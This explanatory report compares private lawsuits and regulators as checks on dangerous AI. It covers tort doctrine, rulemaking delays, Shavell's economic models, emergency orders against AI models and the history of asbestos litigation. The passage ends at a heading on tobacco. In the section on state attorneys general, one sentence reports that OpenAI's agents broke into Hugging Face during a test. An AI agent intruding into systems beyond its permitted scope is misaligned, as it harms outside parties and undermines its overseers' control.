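# Private lawsuits and regulators as checks on dangerous AI: which acts faster, and how well

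## How lawsuits and regulators each restrain a company

In the United States, a company that sells a dangerous product can face legal pressure from both lawsuits and regulators. People injured by the product can sue for money or a court order, which is called private enforcement. A regulator, a public agency with power over the activity, can set safety rules, inspect the company and punish it for breaking them. Car makers, airlines and food producers have long faced both.

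People disagree about whether lawsuits or regulators will act sooner on AI and do more good. Congress has passed little law aimed at AI. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* names the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, as the main example. Families have sued over deaths they blame on chatbots. One Florida family sued Google and the chatbot company Character.AI after a 14-year-old's suicide, and Axios' *Judges may shape AI safety before Congress does* (2026) reported that the companies settled in January 2026. Some lawyers and scholars expect suits like these to restrain dangerous AI before any agency does.

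### A lawsuit, step by step

Suppose a company sells a controller for home boilers that uses AI to save fuel. Now and then the controller overrides a safety cut-off, and carbon monoxide accumulates in the building. A woman in the flat upstairs, who never bought the device, survives with brain damage.

Her suit begins with a complaint. According to U.S. Courts' *Civil Cases*, the complaint describes the injury, explains how the defendant caused it and asks the court for relief. State law governs most injury suits, but a federal court can hear hers if she and the company come from different states and more than $75,000 is at stake. In federal court the company generally has 21 days to answer. It will often file a motion to dismiss first, arguing that the court has no power over the case, or that the law would give her no claim even if everything in her complaint were true. Such a motion can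 end a suit before anyone outside the company has seen its internal documents.

If the judge lets the case go on, discovery follows. Each side must hand over documents, and lawyers question witnesses under oath. The woman's lawyers could get the engineers' test logs and find out whether the company knew about the fault. What they find does not automatically become public, because evidence from discovery is not part of the trial record, according to a U.S. Courts guide for journalists. Either side can also ask for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, by arguing that the parties have no real disagreement about the facts.

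Most lawsuits end before trial, through a judge's ruling or a settlement, and the parties often keep the terms of a settlement private. If a suit does reach a federal jury, six to twelve people decide whether the company is more likely than not responsible, and how much it must pay. The loser can appeal. Unlike a settlement, an appeal court's ruling sets a precedent that guides later cases. *America's AI Rules Are Being Written in Courtrooms* (Jamison and Chelle, 2026) describes how judges define in this way, case by case, what responsible use of AI means.

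If she wins, the company pays compensatory damages for her losses and suffering, and may also owe punitive damages if its conduct was very bad. She could also ask for an injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it. A judge can grant a preliminary injunction before trial and, in an emergency, a temporary restraining order of up to 14 days without telling the company first. The economist Steven Shavell, in *Liability for Accidents* (2005), described the injunction as "effectively privately-initiated regulation". But courts generally reserve injunctions for harm that money cannot repair, so most injury suits are about payment.

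### What the injured person has to prove

Her claim falls under tort law, which covers harm that one person or company wrongfully does to another. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), to show negligence she must prove that the company owed her a duty of care, that it broke that duty, that she suffered an injury the law recognises, and that the breach caused the injury. To prove causation, she must show that the injury would not have happened without the breach, and that the two are linked closely enough that the company could have foreseen the injury.

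A company owes a duty of care to everyone it foreseeably puts at risk, whether or not they are customers. AI developers therefore already owe this duty without any new statute, as van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung argue in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024).

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes even if it took all reasonable care. Courts apply this standard to abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area, and, to varying degrees, to sellers of defective products. It is uncertain whether courts will apply it to AI. In 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues found little case law on whether software counts as a product. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if they see AI as socially useful.

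The liability standard determines how much a court needs to know. Under strict liability, as Shavell sets out, the court only has to measure the harm, but under negligence it must also work out how much care would have been enough and how much the company took. Negligence law also has a gap, because it deals with how carefully a company carries on an activity but seldom with how much of the activity there should be. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil, in *The Case for AI Liability* (2025), expects the same gap with AI: judges will ask whether a developer used well-established safety practices, but not whether it was reasonable to build that kind of system at all.

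A lawsuit from one injured neighbour is a small threat to a large company. A class action lets one or a few plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone with the same grievance, if a judge agrees that the claims are alike enough. When the injuries differ too much, each person files separately and the courts coordinate the cases. In the federal system, a panel of judges can send them all to one judge for the pretrial stages. This is called multidistrict litigation. The R Street Institute's *America's Litigation Addiction Threatens Its AI Leadership* notes that arbitration clauses now divert many consumer disputes from the courts. The customer downstairs may have signed such a clause, though the injured neighbour did not.

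Congress can also block private lawsuits through preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. Since tort law is mostly state law, a federal statute could bar all or part of a plaintiff's suit. An executive order has less power to do this. When President Trump issued one against state AI regulations, Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Order Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* (2026) argued that the courts would not reduce their role.

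### The agency's route

A regulator has only the powers that Congress gives it by statute. If no statute covers boiler controllers that use AI, Congress has to pass one before any agency can do much. If a statute does cover them, the agency can write a rule. The Office of the Federal Register's *A Guide to the Rulemaking Process* (2013) describes the steps.

To make a rule, an agency first drafts a proposal. For a significant rule, it must estimate the costs and benefits, and a White House office, the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, reviews the draft. The agency then publishes the proposal and takes comments from anyone, usually for 30 to 60 days, and for 180 or more when the subject is complex. It must base the final rule on the evidence in its record, not on a count of comments for and against, and respond to the major criticisms. After a second White House review, the agency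 publishes the rule, which generally takes effect at least 30 days later, or 60 days for a major rule, to give Congress time to strike it down. Companies can challenge the rule in court.

Once the rule is in force, inspectors can test controllers that have not yet hurt anybody. If the company has broken the rule, the agency can fine it, order a recall or suspend its licence, depending on the statute. Under a licensing scheme, the company would have needed permission before selling the first controller. Being able to act before anyone is hurt is the regulator's great advantage over the woman upstairs, who has no claim for damages until the gas has reached her.

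Agencies also have shortcuts. In an emergency, an agency with good cause can issue an interim final rule that binds companies from the day of publication. An agency that already has a suitable rule can go straight to inspection, so regulators may act faster on old products than on new ones.

Lawsuits and regulation influence each other. The Office of the Federal Register lists lawsuits among the things that lead agencies to start writing rules. Courts, in turn, treat the breach of a safety rule as strong evidence of negligence. Compliance is evidence of reasonable care, but van der Merwe and colleagues explain that, by default, it does not protect a company from lawsuits.

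### Private plaintiffs, agencies and state attorneys general

Accounts of AI litigation often do not distinguish suits by injured people from suits by states. A state attorney general is the state's chief legal officer, elected by voters in most states. Attorneys general bring civil cases, often under state laws against unfair or deceptive business practices, and use the same complaints, discovery and settlements as other litigants. They do not usually write safety rules or license products. Early in 2026, Kentucky sued Character.AI's parent company, Character Technology. Psychiatric Times (2026) reported that the state accused it of deceptive practices and of "psychologically manipulative interactions with minors".

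Unlike a private plaintiff, an attorney general has public money and investigators, and can often demand documents before filing a suit. A letter from several attorneys general puts pressure on a company even without a suit. More than a dozen asked OpenAI to preserve documents about an incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. Axios took the request as a sign that OpenAI might face scrutiny under existing consumer-protection, privacy or computer-crime laws.

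Ryan Clarkson, whose law firm has brought several suits against AI companies, told Axios that firms like his can act almost like "private attorneys general". He means private lawyers who hold no public office but whose cases also serve the public. The term adds to the confusion between private and state lawsuits. A settlement won by a state is good evidence that courts can influence a company, but weaker evidence of what injured people could have achieved by themselves.

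### Shavell's comparison

The standard economic comparison of lawsuits and regulation is Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). Shavell named four factors that determine which risks a society should leave to liability and which it should regulate.

Whether liability or regulation works better depends partly on who knows more about the risk. If the company knows more than any official could, liability has the edge, because it lets the company choose its precautions and makes it pay for the harm that results. No authority can know, for example, how likely a particular backyard tree is to fall on a garage. Officials may know more where judging a danger takes medical or ecological expertise. Liability is also weaker when the company can't pay for all the harm it might do, or when nobody is likely to sue. A victim may not know what caused a cancer, and a harm spread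 thinly over thousands of people may not be worth suing over for any one of them. Liability has a basic advantage in administrative cost, because the courts do no work until somebody gets hurt, while a regulator costs money either way.

Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, put the first three into mathematics. Let x be what a company spends on care, p(x) the chance of an accident, which falls as x rises, and h the harm if one happens. Society does best when the company picks the x that minimises

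x + p(x)h.

A company that faces only lawsuits minimises something smaller:

x + p(x) · q · min(h, y),

where q is the chance that a victim sues and y is what the company owns. If q is below 1, or y is below h, the company spends too little on care. A regulator does not have that problem, because it simply orders the spending. But it cannot see each company's h, so it sets one standard for all, and the best single standard fits a company of average danger. Safer companies then spend more than they should and more dangerous ones less.

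In his numerical example the companies could each cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm, with every amount equally common. The best rule, if regulation works alone, makes every company spend $86.12 on care. Whether that beats lawsuits depends on how much the threat of a suit is worth:

| Company's assets | Chance of a suit | Better single method | Best required spending with both |
|---|---|---|---|
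| $80,000 | 90% | Lawsuits | $70 |
| $70,000 | 65% | Lawsuits | $76 |
| $60,000 | 50% | Regulation | $86.12 |

In the upper two rows, combining lawsuits and regulation works better than either alone. Fear of a suit pushes the more dangerous companies above the legal minimum, so the regulator can set a lower minimum and demand less of the safer ones. In the bottom row, the threat of a suit is too weak to change any company's behavior, so lawsuits add nothing. Shavell concluded that joint use is "generally socially advantageous", but regulation alone does as well when the threat of suit is very weak, and liability alone is best when every injurer can pay in full and is certain to face a suit.

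An extension of the model covers companies that misjudge their own risk. If they underestimate it, liability works badly, and a regulator with better information can correct the error. Van der Merwe and colleagues see this danger in AI, where the companies most eager to release a system may be the ones that judge it safest, even if that judgment is irrational.

The determinants do not give one answer for AI as a whole. Developers probably know far more about their systems than officials do, which favours liability. But the chance of a suit varies with the harm. Parents can read their child's conversations with a chatbot, while someone whose bank password a thief stole with the help of AI may never learn that AI was involved. The model also leaves open whether courts or regulators act first, because it compares a working court system with a regulator that already has its standard in place.

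### The argument for lawsuits in five premises

The claim that private suits will restrain dangerous AI sooner than regulators can needs all of the following to hold, at least roughly.

1. Suits can start under existing law before an agency can act. The duty of care is already there, and Weil adds that rules need prior agreement about the size of a risk, whereas a suit needs only an injury. Legislatures are not idle, however. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, report that state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150.
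2. Suits bring out what the company knew. Discovery can reach test results and internal warnings that no outsider would otherwise see, provided the case survives a motion to dismiss.
3. Suits cost enough to change conduct. A company that expects to pay for all the harm it does will keep adding precautions for as long as they cost less than the harm they prevent. One that expects a few small settlements may treat them as a running expense.
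4. Courts can tell unreasonable danger from acceptable risk. Some cases are easy. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that a court could infer fault from a driverless car's running a red light, without looking inside the software. Others would require a jury to decide how much testing a new kind of model needed.
5. The harm comes in a form and a size that damages can cover. Interference in an election injures nobody in the way that tort law usually requires, and no company can pay out more than it has.

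Only the first premise is about speed. The other four decide whether a fast suit does any good.

Weil argues that liability should be the "backbone" of AI governance, and Clarkson that existing law can do much of the governing while Washington is gridlocked. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, replies that litigation over asbestos and tobacco brought accountability far too late. Van der Merwe and colleagues value lawsuits as a stopgap and a supplement, but would probably choose regulation if they could have only one. Weil also wants more states to pass narrow strict-liability laws like Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358, which he helped to design. Those laws have to get through a legislature too, so his remedy loses part of the head start that the first premise gives lawsuits.

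## What it means for one check to be faster

To compare how fast lawsuits and regulators act, one has to specify when timing starts and what event ends it. A lawsuit can begin within weeks of an injury and still take years to change anything, while an agency may start late and then stop a product in a day.

### Four intervals

A sensible point to measure speed from is the first credible evidence of harm, meaning reports that would lead a careful outsider to suspect the product. Four intervals begin at that point.

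- **First action:** the time until somebody sues or an agency opens an investigation.
- **First disclosure:** the time until the company's internal evidence about the danger becomes public.
- **First binding constraint:** the time until an order, rule, judgment or settlement legally obliges the company to change its conduct or pay.
- **Industry-wide change:** the time until most companies selling that kind of product have changed what they do.

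In the earlier example of the AI boiler controller, a hospital doctor reports in January that three families with the same model have had carbon monoxide poisoning. A neighbour sues in March. The safety agency opens an investigation in June, and in September it uses an old recall power to take the model off the market. A judge unseals the engineers' warnings in October of the following year, and the company settles the next July. Other manufacturers keep selling similar controllers until the agency's new rule takes effect, seven years after the doctor's report.

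| Interval | Lawsuit | Agency |
|---|---|---|
| First action | 2 months | 5 months |
| First disclosure | 21 months | None |
| First binding constraint | 30 months | 8 months |
| Industry-wide change | None | 84 months |

The lawsuit was faster in the first two rows and the agency in the last two. Without the recall power, the agency would have imposed nothing until its rule, and the lawsuit would have produced the first binding constraint more than four years earlier. The binding constraint matters most for the claim that lawsuits will restrain dangerous AI, because a company can ignore a complaint or an investigation that does not oblige it to do anything.

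### How long rules take

In *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed 58 significant standards that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued between 1981 and 2010. OSHA took an average of seven years and nine months from publicly starting work on a standard to issuing it, and more than half of that time passed before it published a proposal. A standard on construction scaffolds took 19 years. The fastest standard, which set exposure limits for hundreds of air contaminants, took 15 months, but a federal appeals court struck it down because OSHA had not shown that each substance posed a significant risk at existing levels.

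OSHA has to show that employers in every affected industry can meet a standard and afford it. Its staff visit workplaces to collect the evidence, but generally only where the employer lets them in. An industry survey takes at least a year to design and get through White House review, and a panel of small businesses adds about eight months. Priorities also change with each new head of the agency. In the late 1990s OSHA put nearly 50 people, instead of the usual five or so, on a rule about muscle and joint injuries. It finished the rule a year after proposing it. The work delayed other standards, and Congress then cancelled the rule.

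Deadlines seem to help agencies issue rules faster. OSHA took about 55 months in the nine cases where Congress or a court had set a timetable, although in at least three of them Congress had also excused it from some of the usual steps. Since a court can set the timetable, a lawsuit against an agency can speed up a rule.

Procedure makes an even larger difference at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices. In 1975 Congress began to require extra steps for the FTC's general consumer rules, including hearings with cross-examination. Lubbers (2015), in *It's Time to Remove the "Mossified" Procedures for FTC Rulemaking*, found that the seven rules the FTC issued this way took an average of 5.57 years from proposal to final rule. Twelve other rules, for which Congress allowed ordinary notice and comment, took an average of 287 days. But that average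 does not include the time Congress had already spent passing a statute on each of the twelve subjects.

Even a direct order from Congress may not produce a rule on time. In two statutes, passed in 2012 and 2015, Congress told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) to write many rules. GAO's *Traffic Safety* (2022) counted 22 that involved real policy decisions and found that NHTSA had finished six by April 2022. It had missed its deadlines by between about five months and nearly six years. A rule on side-impact tests for child seats needed a new crash-test dummy and was still unfinished after more than ten years. AI rules could be delayed in the same way where there is no agreed test for a danger. NHTSA did later speed up, partly because Congress gave it more money. By a broader count in NHTSA (2024), the agency had completed 34 of the 46 rules that the two statutes required.

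### How long lawsuits take

U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Court — Judicial Caseload Profile* (2026) reports that in the year to June 2026, the median federal civil case took 6.9 months from filing to its end, however it ended, and the median case that reached trial took 33.7 months to get there.

The 6.9-month figure is a poor guide to how long a suit against an AI company would take. It includes quick dismissals and early settlements of every kind, and prisoners' petitions made up nearly 30% of the civil cases filed that year. The figure is also unstable, since it was 22.5 months the year before. The courts had apparently cleared a backlog that earlier year, when the number of civil cases more than three years old fell by over half.

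The time to trial has stayed between 33 and 36 months since 2022, but varies widely by court. The fastest in 2025 were the federal courts of southern Florida, at 16.4 months, and eastern Virginia, at 17.9 (Tata, 2026, *2 'Rocket Dockets' And The Rules That Propel Them*). In the District of Columbia, the latest median is 66.4 months. An appeal adds more time. These figures exclude state courts, which hear many injury suits.

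| Process | Clock starts | Clock stops | Typical time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSHA standards | Agency announces work | Final standard | 93 months (mean) |
| FTC rules, extra steps | Proposal | Final rule | 67 months (mean) |
| FTC rules, ordinary steps | Proposal | Final rule | 9 months (mean) |
| Federal civil cases | Filing | End of the case | 6.9 months (median) |
| Federal civil cases that reach trial | Filing | Trial | 33.7 months (median) |

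None of these figures counts from the first credible evidence of harm. The court figures leave out the time an injured person needs to connect the injury with a product and find a lawyer, and the rule figures leave out the years in which an agency knew of a hazard and did nothing. By these figures, a suit that goes to trial usually reaches it sooner than OSHA finishes a standard, but it takes longer than an FTC rule that Congress has already specifically authorized.

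### Slow to make, quick to apply

But a finished rule does much more than a verdict. If ten companies sell the same dangerous controller, one rule binds all ten from the day it takes effect, and an inspector only has to check whether each controller has the required shut-off. A verdict binds only the company that was sued, so the next injured person has to file a new suit and prove negligence again, though earlier rulings and documents may make this easier.

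Lawsuits need no new statute, and a few agencies can also act without a specific rule. OSHA can cite an employer for failing to protect workers from a recognised hazard even if it has no standard on the subject. It did so after a crowd at a Walmart holiday sale crushed a worker to death in 2008. But GAO reports that OSHA finds this power hard to use when a hazard is just emerging, because it has to prove that the industry already recognises the danger. AI companies could often argue that their industry did not yet recognise the danger in question.

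Courts are also cheap because they act only after harm occurs. *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation* (Shavell, 2012) gives the example of a restaurant sprinkler system that costs $2,000 and cuts the risk of fire from 4% to 1%. A fire does $100,000 of harm, so the sprinklers prevent $3,000 of expected harm and are worth having. Finding out whether a restaurant has them costs $500.

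If inspectors visit every restaurant, enforcement costs $500 per restaurant. If they instead visit at random and fine owners without sprinklers $100,000, they need to visit only 2% of restaurants, because 2% of $100,000 equals the $2,000 an owner saves by not installing sprinklers. Enforcement then costs 2% of $500, or $10 per restaurant.

Under negligence, a court checks for sprinklers only after a fire. An owner without them has a 4% chance of paying $100,000, an expected loss of $4,000, so the owner installs them. With sprinklers, only 1% of restaurants have fires, so enforcement costs the public 1% of $500, or $5 per restaurant.

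In this example, the court's delay does no harm because every owner knows beforehand what the court will require. The developer of a new kind of AI system may have to wait for a ruling on someone's injury to learn what counts as reasonable care, and until then the threat of a suit gives it only a vague idea of what to do. Shavell also assumes that the owner can pay for the fire damage, which his earlier model did not assume.

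### Emergency orders against AI models

Agencies do not always have to write a rule first. On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, used its existing powers under European privacy law to order OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data through ChatGPT. OpenAI had released the chatbot four months earlier, and a data breach had exposed some users' details ten days before the order. The company blocked access from Italy, then restored it at the end of April after adding privacy notices, an age check and a way to object to the use of personal data in training.

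The US Commerce Department got an even quicker result in June 2026. It used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, against two new models from the AI company Anthropic. According to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026), the order covered all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic therefore blocked everyone's access to the models. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) dates the announcement of the suspension to 12 June, the day of the order. Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that the department lifted the controls on 30 June, after the company added more safeguards.

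A private lawsuit is very unlikely to take a leading AI model away from every customer in a day. Together with California's 2023 suspension of the driverless-car company Cruise, these orders show that regulators are not always slow. But the Garante was enforcing privacy law and the Commerce Department was protecting national security, and each happened to have a power that fit the case. An agency that wanted to stop a chatbot from encouraging self-harm might have no such power, and would then have to write a rule or ask Congress for a statute.

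An emergency power may not be enough either. OSHA can issue an emergency standard, effective at once, if workers face "grave danger" and the standard is necessary to protect them. It issued nine between 1971 and 1983, and federal courts blocked or struck down all or part of five. In 1983 it used an emergency standard to lower the limit for asbestos, estimating that six months under the new limit would prevent at least 80 eventual deaths. A court found the projections too uncertain. By 2012 OSHA had not issued another emergency standard. The federal mine safety agency works under a similar test, yet GAO found that it had issued five emergency standards since 1987 without a legal challenge. Its inspectors visit every mine at least twice a year, which probably helps it show that a danger is real.

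### Why courts seldom stop a risk in advance

The closest thing a private plaintiff has to an emergency order is a preliminary injunction. The Supreme Court set out the test for one in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008). The plaintiff has to show that

1. she is likely to win the case in the end,
2. she is likely to suffer irreparable harm before then if the court does nothing,
3. the balance of hardship between the two sides favours her, and
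4. an injunction is in the public interest.

*Winter* also involved an uncertain risk. Environmental groups wanted to restrict the Navy's use of sonar in training off southern California, because sonar can injure whales. The lower courts had thought a possibility of irreparable harm was enough for a preliminary injunction. The Supreme Court held that the harm must be likely, and ruled for the Navy.

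The requirement that irreparable harm be "likely" is a serious obstacle for anyone seeking an injunction over AI, as a suit filed in November 2026 does. Suppose good evidence gives a 5% chance that a model will help somebody release a pathogen this year and kill 10,000 people. That is 500 expected deaths, and a regulator that weighs costs against benefits could easily decide to act. A judge applying *Winter* would have to ask whether this particular plaintiff is likely to suffer the harm, and the plaintiff almost certainly isn't. Some appeals courts accept a weaker case on the merits when the hardship falls mostly on the plaintiff, but they still require irreparable harm to be likely.

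The test for a preliminary injunction is easier to meet when a product is already hurting people and will keep doing so, because money can't undo a death. Even then, the plaintiff needs strong evidence early, often before discovery has produced any. Federal rules also require her to post security to cover the company's losses if the injunction turns out to be wrong. For a widely used AI model that sum could be enormous, though judges have some freedom to set it low.

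### The Supreme Court and agency power

Two Supreme Court decisions of June 2024 weakened federal agencies. One of them, *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, ended *Chevron* deference, the 40-year-old practice under which judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Judges now decide for themselves what the statute means. This makes it riskier for regulators to save time by stretching an old statute to cover AI, because they can no longer count on a court to accept their reading and may need a new statute. An injured person can still sue for negligence without relying on an agency's reading of a statute.

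*SEC v. Jarkesy* concerned fines for fraud that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, imposed through in-house proceedings. The Supreme Court held that this violated the Seventh Amendment, which guarantees a jury in many civil cases. In dissent, Justice Sotomayor warned that the ruling could endanger more than 200 statutes that let agencies impose penalties.

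The Court narrowed that threat on 4 June 2026, in one of two decisions issued that day that JURIST's *US Supreme Court clarifies agency powers in pair of new rulings* (2026) describes as favourable to regulators. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had fined telephone companies, including AT&T ($57 million) and Verizon ($47 million), for failing to protect customers' location data. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains that the Court upheld the system by eight votes to one, but only because the fines are not binding. If a company refuses to pay, the Justice Department has five years to sue and must prove the whole case to a jury.

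The FCC kept its power to fine, but a company that refuses to pay owes nothing until the government wins in court. The Congressional Research Service says more companies may now wait for a trial. If they do, the FCC will have to wait for the courts, as private plaintiffs do. The case was already slow. News reports revealed the misuse of location data in 2018, the FCC issued its fines in 2024, and in 2026 the Court confirmed its power to issue them.

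*Jarkesy* matters much less for orders that do not demand money, such as recalls and suspended permits. The Court has also long allowed agencies to decide foreign commerce cases without a jury. An export control order like the one against Anthropic is therefore less vulnerable to a *Jarkesy* challenge than a fine for deceiving consumers.

### Problems in reading the record

Companies often change before anyone forces them to. In 2006 campaigners asked OSHA for an emergency standard on diacetyl, a butter flavouring that had given workers in microwave popcorn factories a severe lung disease. Manufacturers improved their ventilation, used less diacetyl or switched to other ingredients. OSHA officials told GAO that this left them with less evidence that an emergency standard was necessary. By the fourth interval, much of the industry had changed before any rule required it to. It is difficult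 to say what caused the change, because the medical evidence was alarming, OSHA might have acted, and sick workers had already won large jury verdicts against a flavouring manufacturer.

A check that works well can also be hard to detect, because companies act in anticipation of it. If the fear of being sued led to sprinklers that prevented every fire in Shavell's example, there would be no lawsuits to count. An absence of lawsuits might therefore mean either that companies are afraid of being sued or that they have no reason to fear it.

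The well-known cases are also a biased sample, favoring lawsuits that succeeded and agencies that were slow. People remember asbestos and tobacco because the plaintiffs eventually won a great deal of money, whereas a hazard nobody sued over leaves no verdict to study. GAO examined OSHA and NHTSA after critics had complained that they were slow, and auditors seldom examine an agency that deals with a danger promptly.

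Even the averages leave out failures. OSHA began work on a silica standard in 1997 and had not finished by 2012, so the 93-month average excludes it. Lubbers found six FTC proposals that lasted 8.66 years on average and never became rules. The median time to trial also excludes suits that judges dismissed or that are still pending. A fairer comparison would start with a list of hazards, measure time from the first credible evidence of each, and include those on which neither a court nor an agency ever acted.

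## Asbestos, tobacco and opioids

Asbestos, cigarettes and prescription opioids are common examples in debates over whether lawsuits can restrain a dangerous industry. In all three cases, companies kept selling a harmful product long after good evidence of the harm had appeared, and federal rules were weak or missing for much of that time. The lawsuits were not typical, but the main dates are clear enough to time both litigation and regulation from the same starting point.

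### Asbestos: forty years before a suit or a limit

Asbestos is a fire-resistant mineral fibre that American companies put in pipe insulation, cement, floor tiles and brakes for most of the twentieth century. Inhaled fibres scar the lungs (asbestosis) and can cause lung cancer and mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen.

The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, recounted the early medical evidence on asbestos in *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products Corporation* (1973). An English doctor reported a case of asbestosis in 1924, in someone who had woven asbestos for twenty years. The first American compensation claim came in 1927, and British investigators examined textile factories in 1928 and 1929. By the mid-1930s the medical profession everywhere accepted the hazard, so 1929 is a reasonable starting point for measuring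 how quickly courts and regulators responded.

The suit that opened the modern litigation came forty years later. Clarence Borel had worked with asbestos insulation since 1936. A biopsy in January 1969 showed that he had asbestosis, and in October he sued eleven manufacturers. The delay was partly due to the disease, which usually takes ten to twenty-five years to show, and sometimes longer. A 1945 survey of Navy shipyard workers found only three cases and concluded that the work was relatively safe, but 95% of the men had done it for less than ten years. Workers' compensation laws also contributed to the delay, because they let injured workers collect without proving fault but generally bar them from suing their employers. Borel therefore had to sue the companies that made the insulation.

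Borel also needed a recent change in the law. The jury found four of the six remaining manufacturers negligent, but it also found that Borel had been careless, which under Texas law at the time defeated a negligence claim. His widow, who had taken over the suit after his death, won on strict liability instead, because the companies had sold a dangerous product without adequate warning. The Texas Supreme Court had adopted that form of strict liability only in 1967. The jury set the damages at $79,436, and the Fifth Circuit upheld the verdict in 1973. The court held that a manufacturer must test its product and know what an expert would know about it. None of these companies had tested how the dust affected the workers who used their insulation.

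Regulators also acted late, but slightly before Borel won. In December 1970 Congress passed the law that created OSHA. On 29 May 1971 the agency limited asbestos to 12 fibres per cubic centimetre of workplace air, a figure it took from an existing rule for federal contractors. According to *The History of OSHA's Asbestos Rulemakings and Some Distinctive Approaches* (Martonik, Nash and Grossman, 2001), the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, asked in November for an emergency limit of 2 fibres, as in Britain. OSHA issued one of 5 fibres within five weeks. Six months later it made that limit permanent, with a reduction to 2 fibres from July 1976.

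That is far quicker than the nearly eight years OSHA later took, on average, to issue a standard. The agency explained its 1972 decision in two pages that cited no studies, whereas its later standard on the solvent methylene chloride came with 106 pages of explanation. But the early asbestos limits were much too weak. OSHA lowered the limit to 0.2 fibres in 1986 and to 0.1 in 1994, a fiftieth of what it had allowed in 1972, and even then it thought workers faced a significant risk.

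### The ban that arrived after the market had gone

American companies' use of asbestos rose from 660,000 metric tons in 1950 to a record 803,000 in 1973, then fell 98% to 14,600 tons by 2000, according to *Asbestos*, a review for the US Geological Survey (Flanagan, 2021).

It is hard to tell how much lawsuits contributed to this decline. Asbestos use peaked in the year of the *Borel* ruling, but the first federal ban on some asbestos products came that same year, and OSHA's limits were already raising the cost of working with the material. Flanagan attributes the decline to "health and liability issues" without separating the two. The best evidence that lawsuits contributed is that use kept falling through the 1990s, after the government had tried and failed to ban asbestos.

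The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began work on an asbestos ban in 1979 and issued it in 1989. The ban would have ended almost all uses in three stages. EPA estimated that it would save 202 lives, or 148 if future benefits are discounted, at a cost of $450 million to $800 million, or roughly $2 million to $5 million a life.

Manufacturers challenged EPA's asbestos ban, and the Fifth Circuit struck it down in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991). The Toxic Substances Control Act required EPA to support a ban with "substantial evidence", a stricter test than most agency rules face. The court faulted EPA for not letting the companies cross-examine all of its witnesses and, more seriously, for waiting until after the hearings to reveal a method of estimating exposure that accounted for most of the ban's expected benefit for some products. It also thought EPA had not properly considered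 less burdensome measures. After the ruling, EPA did not try to ban another chemical under the act until Congress strengthened it in 2016.

EPA finally banned chrysotile, the only type of asbestos still in commercial use, in March 2024. In 2025 the Trump administration said it would reconsider the ban, then changed its mind about three weeks later, as E&E News' *EPA upholds Biden-era asbestos ban* reported. On 19 November 2026 the Fifth Circuit dismissed the last challenges to the ban in *Texas Chemistry Council v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (2026). Chemical companies' associations thought the ban went too far, while a steelworkers' union and a group of health organisations and firefighters thought it did not go far enough. None of them had proved standing, which required showing that the rule injured them or their members in a way that a court could put right.

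The ban therefore remains in force, but the judges did not decide whether EPA had justified it. Another panel of the same court had struck down a similar EPA rule earlier in 2026, so the agency's power over chemicals is still uncertain. The rule does not cover asbestos already in old buildings (Gelman 2026, *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands*). There was also little left to ban, since American companies used an estimated 50 tons in 2025, all of it in chlorine production (Flanagan 2026, *Asbestos*). Most of those plants must switch to other materials by 2029 and the rest by 2036.

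### What asbestos victims received

Plaintiffs filed a huge number of suits after *Borel*. In a RAND Corporation study, *Asbestos Litigation Costs, Compensation, and Alternatives*, Carroll, Hensler and colleagues (2005) counted about 730,000 claimants by the end of 2002, against at least 8,400 companies and other organisations. Defendants and insurers had spent $70 billion. Of every dollar, 42 cents reached the claimants, 31 cents went on defence costs, and 27 cents went to the claimants' lawyers and related expenses. The claimants received about $29 billion, or some $40,000 each on average, though payments differed greatly between dying workers and those with no symptoms.

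Johns-Manville, the largest American asbestos manufacturer, filed for bankruptcy in August 1982. It could still pay its bills, but expected far more claims than it could meet. The filing halted the suits against the company, and a trust took over the claims. By mid-2004 at least 73 companies with many asbestos claims had gone bankrupt. Such trusts pay faster and at lower cost than courts, according to Carroll and colleagues, but they pay only a fraction of what they agree a claim is worth.

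Carroll and colleagues also doubt that the later suits deterred much. As the original manufacturers ran out of money, plaintiffs' lawyers turned to companies with weaker links to asbestos. In the 1990s about 90% of new claimants did not have cancer, and many could still live normally. If executives think that being sued has little to do with their own conduct, they have no reason to change it. This objection does not apply to the suits of the 1970s, which targeted companies that had known of the danger and warned nobody.

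The asbestos bill will keep growing for decades. The American Academy of Actuaries (2002) reported estimates of $200 billion to $275 billion for the eventual total. About 2,000 Americans a year were dying of mesothelioma at the time.

### Why smokers kept losing

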